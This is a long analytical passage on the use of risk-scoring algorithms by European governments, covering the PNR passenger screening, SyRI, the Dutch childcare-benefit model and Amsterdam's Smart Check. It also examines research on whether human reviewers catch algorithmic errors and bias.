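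Gerards (2023), in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system*, takes a middle position. She finds the passage ambiguous and thinks it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. In her reading, the judges would like people to set the criteria, or at least apply or check them.

The most convincing answer depends on what the training produces. If the result is a rule such as "paid in cash, booked within 48 hours, on one of these six routes", officials can read it, look for unfair effects, add exonerating circumstances and adopt it as their own. This would be consistent with both the wording of the judgment and its reasons. Using a large neural network that nobody can interpret would be consistent only with the wording, even if a senior official had formally approved it.

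The literal wording might also permit a system that proposes a change every month and waits for an official to accept it. But an official who cannot tell what the change does is hardly reviewing it. The judgment would be easier to apply if it had relied on whether people can explain the criteria, and not so heavily on whether the software can change them.

Freezing a model also has a drawback. Gerards compares training an algorithm to taking a snapshot, because information about suspects and their habits keeps changing and an algorithm that cannot adapt soon loses its relevance. An algorithm that updates itself stays current, but people easily lose track of how it works.

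### German police data and a secret Dutch risk model

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in February 2023, when it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and analyse their own databases. Hesse's police were already using a platform called hessenDATA, built on software from the US company Palantir. The judges accepted that such analysis can be legitimate, but found both laws unconstitutional because the laws let the police use it without sufficiently specific grounds and set hardly any limits on the data or methods.

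The German court reasoned that an analysis intrudes more deeply into people's privacy the more data it draws on and the more freedom it gives the software in how to search. A search that begins with facts the police already have is less intrusive than an open search for statistical anomalies. The judges saw a particular danger that self-learning systems would develop patterns further or generate new ones, instead of applying patterns that officers had chosen for criminological reasons.

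A legislature can therefore let the police use the analysis on weaker grounds if it tightly restricts the data and the method in advance. If it leaves them open, the police may use the analysis only when there is a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. Under this approach, fixing the pattern in advance is one way to make a search less intrusive, but it isn't required for every search.

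The Hamburg provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023, and its parliament amended the law that year. The legal dispute has since spread to other states, including Bavaria, where the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, filed a constitutional complaint in 2025 against the police's use of Palantir software.

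In the Netherlands, the dispute was about the secrecy of the government's System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour to them. It denied that SyRI was a self-learning system, but gave the District Court of The Hague no information it could use to verify this.

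In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent and verifiable enough. The law did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report on them. The judges also saw a risk of bias, since the government had used the system only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

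People can debate a pre-set pattern only if they are allowed to read it. Even if the Dutch government was right that SyRI did not learn, the people it flagged could not benefit from that, because neither they nor a judge on their behalf could object to an indicator they had never seen.

The CJEU tried to reconcile secrecy with the right to object. While an authority is still handling a case, it may withhold the criteria, but it must ensure that the passenger can understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program operates, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless State security is at stake. The compromise is sensible but awkward at the first stage, because it is hard to explain how a rule about cash payments works without revealing what it looks for.

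### Readable rules can still be bad rules

The case for pre-set patterns is strongest when something goes wrong, because a data protection officer or a judge can read the rule that flagged a passenger, identify the condition responsible, and ask who added it and on what evidence. The unit can also test a proposed rule on old data before it affects anyone. The rule does not change by itself, so the unit uses the same rule it tested, although the rule's error rate may shift when passengers' behaviour changes.

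A rule that people can read may still be biased. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* warns that automated screening "codifies assumptions" linking personal characteristics to particular risks. The CJEU wants units to draw on human experience, but Gerards argues that officials think in stereotypes too, so replacing an algorithm with their judgement may only replace one risk of discrimination with another. She also doubts that profiles made by people would produce fewer false flags.

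A criterion that names a small travel agency may pick out mostly members of one ethnic community, even though the software holds no data on ethnicity. National authorities were therefore too optimistic when they told the European Commission that nobody can base a criterion on ethnic origin, religion or other sensitive matters because their computer systems block or delete such data. Four member states had also failed to write the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly into their national law.

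Deleting the sensitive data even makes this kind of discrimination harder to measure, because a unit that does not know passengers' ethnic origin cannot easily compare how often it flags different groups. A readable rule still makes prejudice easier to notice if someone is looking for it, since they may suspect that the travel agency stands in for ethnicity. An opaque model might offer no such clue.

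Rules also go out of date as smugglers change their routes, and the European Commission considers it crucial that staff notice these changes quickly. To do so, staff need to know which of their flags led to anything, but the authorities that receive the flags often withhold this information, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. Staff who never hear about the results may keep using a rule just because nobody has complained about it.

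Privacy rules also make false positives harder to predict. The European Commission had argued that units need five years of data on all passengers to establish reliable benchmarks, partly because some threats are rare or seasonal. The CJEU allowed units to keep everyone's records for only six months, and after that only the records of passengers with an objective link to terrorism or serious crime. This limit protects millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but it means that in August a unit can no longer test a criterion for Christmas smuggling on the records of ordinary travellers from the previous December.

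Criteria that are easy to understand can also be easy to evade, as the Dutch government feared. A courier who learns that cash attracts attention can pay by card. Other signs are harder to avoid. A smuggler who takes a long, expensive route to bypass a well-guarded airport would have to give up that advantage to look normal. Secrecy is therefore more useful for criteria that are easy to evade, and an agency that wants to withhold all its criteria should have to explain why.

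Careful drafting does not solve the problem of rare targets. Suppose that ten out of a million passengers are smuggling drugs, and that the software flags 5,900 of the million, as it would at the 2019 rate. Even if all ten smugglers are among them, only one flag in 590 is right. If reviewers then forward 1,100 of the flagged people, again at the 2019 rate, and never discard a smuggler, 99% of those forwarded are still innocent.

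A larger share of the flags is right if the targets are more common. With 1,000 offenders per million passengers, up to 17% of the flags could be right. The directive covers many kinds of serious crime, so the same system may work tolerably for drug smuggling and very badly for terrorism.

If there are ten smugglers among a million people, most flags can be right only if the criteria pick out fewer than 20 people. Officials can write such a narrow rule if they know something specific, for example that a suspected trafficker's credit card has paid for someone else's ticket. But then they are following a lead from a person they already suspect rather than looking for a general pattern of behaviour.

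## What can people still decide when the machine finds the pattern?

From 2013 to 2019, Dutch officials used a learned model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefits to check before payment. Training determined how much each fact about a family counted, so nobody had to write a criterion like the cash ticket in passenger screening. But people decided which facts the model could use, which old applications it was trained on and how many new ones staff would check. In *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, the law professor Emily Berman argues that learned models always carry the "values, biases, and judgment calls" of the people who build them, and that someone who examines only the finished algorithm may not notice.

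### Who makes which choice

| Choice | What people settle | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the model predicts fraud, any error, or something vaguer | The agency |
| Past cases | Which old decisions serve as examples, and what counts as a correct answer | The agency, with its developers or a vendor |
| Variables | Which facts the model may use | Legislatures bar some, developers choose among the rest |
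| Fairness measure | Which differences between groups are acceptable | The agency, or the vendor of a finished product |
| Threshold | Which scores lead to a flag | The agency, often according to its staff numbers |
| Retraining and withdrawal | When to change the model or stop using it | The agency, sometimes under pressure from politicians, regulators or courts |

If an agency buys a finished product, the vendor may have already settled several of these matters. In 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Berman recounts its finding that the tool wrongly classed Black defendants as risks about twice as often as white ones. Researchers at the company that made the tool replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. The two sides measured fairness differently, and a court that bought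 the tool without choosing a measure itself had in effect adopted the company's measure.

### What a lower cut-off does to the reviewers

The invented agency from the first section flags 5,000 of its 100,000 claims and finds 1,000 of the 2,000 wrongly paid ones. Suppose its managers lower the cut-off to find more of them, so that the system flags 10,000 claims. The agency has 15,400 reviewer hours a year, equivalent to roughly ten full-time staff.

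| | Old cut-off | Lower cut-off | Extra flags only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly paid claims among them | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Correct claims among them | 4,000 | 8,600 | 4,600 |
| Precision | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Share of all wrongly paid claims | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Reviewer hours per flag | 3.1 | 1.5 | |

Precision falls from 20% to 14% overall, but only 8% of the extra flags are right. That is still four times the base rate, so the managers could fairly say that the model beats chance even on those flags.

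Whether the agency gains anything depends on how many wrongly paid claims reviewers can recognise in half the time. If they recognise 90% when they have 3.1 hours for each claim, they stop 900 payments. With 1.5 hours, they must recognise at least 64% of the 1,400 wrongly paid claims that reach them to stop as many. Below that, the agency investigates twice as many people and stops fewer wrong payments. It could instead hire ten more reviewers and keep 3.1 hours for each claim. The present staff spend 15.4 hours for every wrongly paid claim that reaches them, and the new staff would spend 38.5 hours for each additional one.

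Whoever sets the threshold also decides how carefully reviewers can examine each case, usually without meeting them. In the Dutch childcare model, staff capacity influenced the threshold. Officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, then used any spare capacity to check the highest scores below that. Two families with the same score below 0.8 could therefore be treated differently because one had applied in a quieter month.

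### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority, trained its risk classification model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. Every month the model gave new and changed applications a score between 0 and 1. An official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, contains 42 variables that the childcare version used between 2014 and 2019, only 11 of them every year. Some relate directly to the claim, such as whether the child lived with the applicant. Others describe the applicant's circumstances, such as whether they had a partner, received welfare or had failed to pay their health insurance. Until 2018 the variables also included whether the applicant was Dutch.

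The officials who checked the selected applications did not learn which variables had raised the score. The tax authority stated in writing that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case", according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. There may be good reasons to hide a score from a reviewer, but an official who knows neither the score nor the grounds for it cannot notice that the grounds are bad. These officials therefore could not have objected that the model was counting foreign nationality against people.

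The regulator had to work to establish that the model used applicants' nationality. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that officials did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Two years later the director of Toeslagen, the authority's benefits office, conceded that the information given to the regulator about nationality was wrong or incomplete.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the use of nationality unlawful because it was unnecessary and the agency could have used a less intrusive method. It also found the practice discriminatory because nothing objectively justified the distinction. Nationality is relevant to childcare benefit, since a foreign parent's entitlement depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands. But the model recorded only whether someone was Dutch, not whether they lived there lawfully, so it raised the risk scores of foreigners whose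 right to the benefit nobody disputed.

In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data. The minister accepted the findings. Developers had already dropped the variable for a different reason. When they retrained the model in 2018, they found that nationality no longer helped it predict errors. If it had still helped, the retraining would have given them no reason to remove it.

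Barring a variable also does little if another variable carries the same information. The model sometimes used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency's own privacy assessment described as a way "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands". The finance ministry reported in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (April 2022) that the median age of these numbers was two years among the childcare applicants whom officials checked after the model selected them, and 28 years among all recipients.

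The same analysis shows how different the two groups were in other ways:

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected applicants | All recipients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% |
| Have a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |

These gaps do not prove that the flags were wrong. The ministry points out that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. But it could not tell a reasonable focus on large claims from unfair suspicion, because the variables reinforced or weakened one another and their weights kept changing. The agency's records had not kept up with changes to the model, and the ministry could not recover the scores on individual variables for 2014.

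People also lost control over how the scores were used. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister disclosed that the agency had added the scores to internal fraud assessments, used them to choose addresses for joint investigations by several public bodies, and consulted them in inquiries into terrorist financing (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Only months earlier, the government had told parliament that the agency did not use the model in its investigations of organised fraud. A score meant to find mistakes in benefit forms is poor evidence about terrorism, even if the developers chose its variables well.

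### Did officials treat the selected families more harshly?

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. That share may overstate the model's precision, and so its advantage over the invented agency's 20%, because much of what officials counted as an error may have been trivial. Until the end of 2019, they applied the rules so strictly that they could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it over missing information or a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The agency also had no random sample to show how often the same officials would have cut the benefits of families the model had not selected.

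The Dutch government's evaluation, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined the narrower question of whether officials treated these applicants more harshly than people who came to their attention in other ways. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 1,200 of its files and 1,200 others, and two professors checked the method. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was selected by a simple rule that officials had set themselves, which treated a large benefit as a high risk.

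The evaluators found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them. In some respects, treatment was milder. When a childcare applicant didn't fully answer a request for information, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of 197 from the comparison group. Both figures are poor, because applicants who got no reminder had their benefit reduced or cancelled straight away. For housing benefit, the comparison group was unsuitable because officials had often checked those people shortly before.

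This is useful evidence about the officials, but not about whether the model selected the right people, which the evaluators deliberately did not judge. If every selected family gets the same harsh treatment, the selection determines who is treated harshly, and the model selected foreigners, single parents and poor families far more often than others.

The evaluation also helps to show that most victims of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal cannot have come under suspicion through the model's monthly selections, although the model often gets the blame. In the scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned in 2021. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims. The wider use of its scores may still have affected some of the other victims. A better-designed model would have spared some families,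 but officials would still have applied the same harsh rules to the rest.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam started designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. At the time, caseworkers read each new application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

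The developers of Amsterdam's welfare model trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, they used 15 variables, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postal codes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so that staff can see what raised a score.

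A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables. In March 2022 the recipients' council called for an end to the project, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city did not stop. The elected city council had even less influence. Officials told its members about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of work.

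### Fair by which measure?

The city let investigators recheck applications that the first version had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the results were fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom, gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
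|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, which looks like bias against Dutch applicants. By the other three measures, the model looks biased in their favour. Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second as too concerned with the model's efficiency.

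The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The percentages imply that investigators considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others in this data worth investigating. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and precision *p*, the share of a group that the model wrongly flags is

*rb*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

If recall and precision are the same for both groups, a larger share of people must be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. To equalise this share, developers have to accept that the model misses more problems in one group or that a larger share of its flags are mistaken in the other. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. But no imperfect model can close all the gaps while the base rates differ.

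The base rates came from officials' judgements. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, so part of the difference between 47% and 60% may reflect whom investigators tended to suspect. A fairness test that takes those judgements as the truth cannot detect this.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among applications that had needed no investigation. This nearly removed the gap in the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the share of wrong flags. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not tested. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that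 equal treatment by nationality could still hide unequal treatment of groups such as migrant women.

### The pilot, and why the city stopped it

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The city says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says June to August. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, reversing the original pattern. With so few applications, some of this reversal could be due to chance. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved one.

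The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Suppose that half the training cases were worth investigating, that the scores were accurate for those cases, and that 7% is the true rate among real applicants. The city's threshold of 0.56 would then correspond to only about a 9% chance that an applicant was worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

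It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, fits the second account better, since it describes an employee checking each flag after the model had made it.

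In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam's decision to go back to its caseworkers was defensible, but it did not leave applicants with a fair process. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than men and foreigners. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the move "a decision to go back to the analog process". In a register entry last changed in September 2025, the city lists the model as out of use but still states that it is better than staff at picking out applications worth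 investigating, although the pilot had shown no such advantage.

### Can good design replace a reviewer?

Designers can compare whole groups, unlike a reviewer with a single file. The Department for Work and Pensions found the age differences in its advances model this way. Amsterdam's developers discovered that their first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others, before it affected anyone's application. But Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

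But designers see only what is in the data. Smart Check counted the addresses an applicant had on file, so the model may score a woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner the same as someone concealing where they live. No threshold or fairness measure can distinguish the two, but a reviewer can ask her why she moved. Designers also test a model on past applicants, and Amsterdam's pilot showed that the results can quickly stop holding for new ones.

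Berman argues that the use of learned models should depend on how much discretion the law gives officials. She accepts predictions where officials have broad discretion, mistakes have fairly minor consequences and the gains in efficiency are large, but not where rules closely constrain the decision. She writes about policing and national security, but her distinction also applies to benefits. An agency has wide discretion over which applications to check and very little over who is entitled to money, so a model is easier to defend for selecting applications to check than for deciding them. Formally, the childcare model only selected applications. But the families it selected could face a delayed payment followed by a severe decision, so selecting a family by mistake could have serious consequences.

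Under Smart Check, officials handling applications the model had not flagged could also send them to the investigators, which gave the city some chance of catching what the model missed. The Dutch finance ministry drew a similar lesson from the childcare model and recommended random samples or control groups, and regular feedback to the developers from the officials who handle the cases. The childcare officials could have told the developers which flags proved unfounded, but not which variable had caused them, because the agency never showed them why the model had selected a family.

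## Do officials who review recommendations catch the mistakes?

Officials who check passenger records in Europe discard about four flags in five, and nobody knows whether they discard the right ones. The same doubt applies to most kinds of review. A reviewer who overturned one recommendation in ten at random would look independent, but would catch only a tenth of the mistakes and spoil a tenth of the correct recommendations. Reviewers are useful only if they are more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones. Measuring that requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, so the best evidence comes from experiments and from one well-documented software fault.

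### Automation bias, aversion and stereotypes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official makes an *error of commission* by acting on wrong advice, for example by refusing a benefit when a bank statement in the file shows the claimant qualifies. An official makes an *error of omission* by missing a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the system did not flag it.

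The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to ignore useful recommendations, often after seeing the system make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have studied automation bias largely in diagnostic tasks such as monitoring a cockpit, where somebody could in principle know the answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly dealt with forecasts of what people will do, which even the best forecaster sometimes gets wrong. Public officials face both kinds of task, such as establishing whether a claimant lives with a partner and predicting whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Results from cockpits may therefore not carry over to courts.

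*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits a stereotype and disregarding it otherwise. This is harder to notice because an official who does it may override many recommendations and so look conscientious.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires knowing the correct, unbiased outcome, and the system's developer and the agency using it may disagree about what that is, especially when it comes to fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

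### Members of the public judging defendants

In online experiments from 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict how criminal defendants would behave if a court released them before trial. Some participants saw a risk assessment algorithm's prediction and others did not. The cases came from real records, so the researchers could check every answer.

Green (2022) summarizes these and similar experiments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are usually wrong when they depart from it. Participants struggled to judge the algorithm's accuracy and showed racial bias in how they used its advice.

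In another experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen studied 2,140 lay participants and found that a risk assessment also changed how they weighed risk when deciding whom to detain. Other researchers observed a similar shift among judges and law students in simulated cases. A judge must balance the risk of releasing someone against that person's liberty, but a risk score draws attention only to the risk. Even a perfectly accurate score can therefore distort the decision, and a reviewer who looks only for wrong scores will not notice the distortion.

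The participants in the pretrial experiments had no legal training and no defendant in front of them, so the results are weak evidence about professionals. But professionals do make similar mistakes. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police officers trusted the system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often override advice to release a defendant. Neither group was good at telling when the system was wrong.

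### Dutch citizens, civil servants and police officers

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat (2021) gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and a second study with 904 people had the same result.

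The comparison tests only whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, and they might follow bad advice equally often from both. An official who believes a wrong recommendation as readily from a computer as from a trusted colleague has no special bias towards automation, but still misses the mistake.

The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

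In the 2023 version of their research, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc added an experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They ran the experiment shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which they think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but no civil servants took the same test before the scandal, so the explanation may instead be that officials differ from the general public.

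Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report in *‘Just like I thought’* that Dutch police officers who tried a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Such officers catch the system's mistakes when their intuition is right, but override advice that could have corrected them when it is wrong. As Selten and his co-authors recognise, this limits what an agency can gain by making its system fairer, because officers may accept the fair recommendations only when they already agree with them.

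### Professionals followed biased advice as readily as fair advice

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination by a biased system, in an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

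First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of how well they would work, and took part in a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their variables, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither.

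Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers had warned those with the generic model about its bias, telling them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, it showed two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female".

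The warning and the display did not affect how often the professionals followed the advice. Without any model, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

But according to Gaudeul and colleagues, these professionals followed the machine's advice in only 55% of cases, not much more often than if they had tossed a coin to choose between the two applicants. Most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. They ignored the advice too often to benefit from its accuracy, though its bias still affected their choices.

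Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality also tended to choose accordingly, and neither model's advice changed this tendency. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Adding up numbers for five minutes is not much like a real job, and none of the participants were deciding on benefits or visas. In follow-up interviews, volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. This suggests a problem that public agencies probably share, though only 13 people were interviewed. The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

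### Child-welfare staff who worked around a fault

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child was to be later removed from the home or reported again.

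If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

Some of the scores were then distorted because the database wrongly returned zeros when the tool looked up certain facts about a family. Most scores stayed close to the correct value, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the staff had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 calls in which the staff had a genuine choice.

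| Group of calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---:|
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the county introduced the tool | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after it did | 71% |
| Tool displayed "mandatory", rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Tool displayed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

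The tool changed which families the staff investigated, but the share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. They sometimes overrode the tool, declining a third of the "mandatory" investigations even though this required a supervisor's approval.

In the last two rows, the staff saw similar scores for both groups but investigated about twice as many of the families whose corrected risk score was higher. The corrected score was a model's estimate, so the staff's agreement with it doesn't prove they were right. However, the social workers who visited the families also found more cause for concern in the higher-risk group. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

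The staff were less good at noticing when the tool overstated risk. They investigated 57% of the calls that it had wrongly marked as mandatory, and among calls with lower displayed scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. Some families were therefore investigated partly because of a database error. The staff may have thought it worse to miss an abused child than to make an unnecessary visit.

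The staff had not discovered the fault. The tool did not show them the facts it had used, so they could not see the zeros. They listened to the caller, looked up the family's records themselves and formed a view that was often better than the displayed score. They could correct many individual cases without realising that the software was faulty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this access to the original records was a key reason for the result. Another reason may be that the staff had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. The data end in December 2017, so they cannot show whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

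### Job centres and police stations

Administrative records cover many more decisions than the experiments do, but they do not show which recommendations were wrong. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Caseworkers could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Poland abandoned the profiling that year.

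Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Officers may raise the risk level if they think it is too low. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases.

These figures suggest that officials don't routinely correct the software, though a low rate of overrides could also mean that the system is usually right. In Allegheny County, by contrast, hotline staff rejected about 34% of the "mandatory" investigations, although rejecting one took extra effort.

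### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments put a lot of trust in reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

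His first criticism is that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. A rule against purely automated decisions can lead an agency to add an official who approves everything. A rule that protects officials' discretion assumes they will use it to correct mistakes, but they often fail to. Agencies also tend to introduce algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

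The second criticism, from Green, is that promising human review makes people more willing to accept a bad system and lets the agencies that buy it and the companies that make it blame the reviewer when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

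Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 Wisconsin judgment. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS reoffending scores if they kept their discretion, and it upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to buy a score that may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway.

Green's first criticism is a little too broad. He gives the Allegheny study only half a sentence, and much of his other evidence comes from experiments with lay people. The later European research supports his doubt that reviewers remove a system's bias, but it does not show that they defer to whatever the system recommends.

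The second criticism is stronger because it does not depend on the first. Even if Detroit's detectives had caught every false match, their chief would still have been responsible for a system that was nearly always wrong. Green therefore wants agencies to justify their systems publicly before using them, with evidence that the proposed oversight works.

### Is the trouble in the mind or in the job?

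Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research focused too much on the mental limits that make people rely on automation. In her study of Polish job centres, she finds that policy, the organisation, caseworkers' professionalism and the technology shape what caseworkers do.

Polish caseworkers changed only a tiny share of profiles, and automation bias may not be the only reason. AlgorithmWatch mentioned a belief that the computer was objective, but also a lack of time and a fear of trouble with supervisors. A caseworker with a queue of people waiting can notice that a profile is wrong and still have good reason to leave it unchanged, which is not automation bias.

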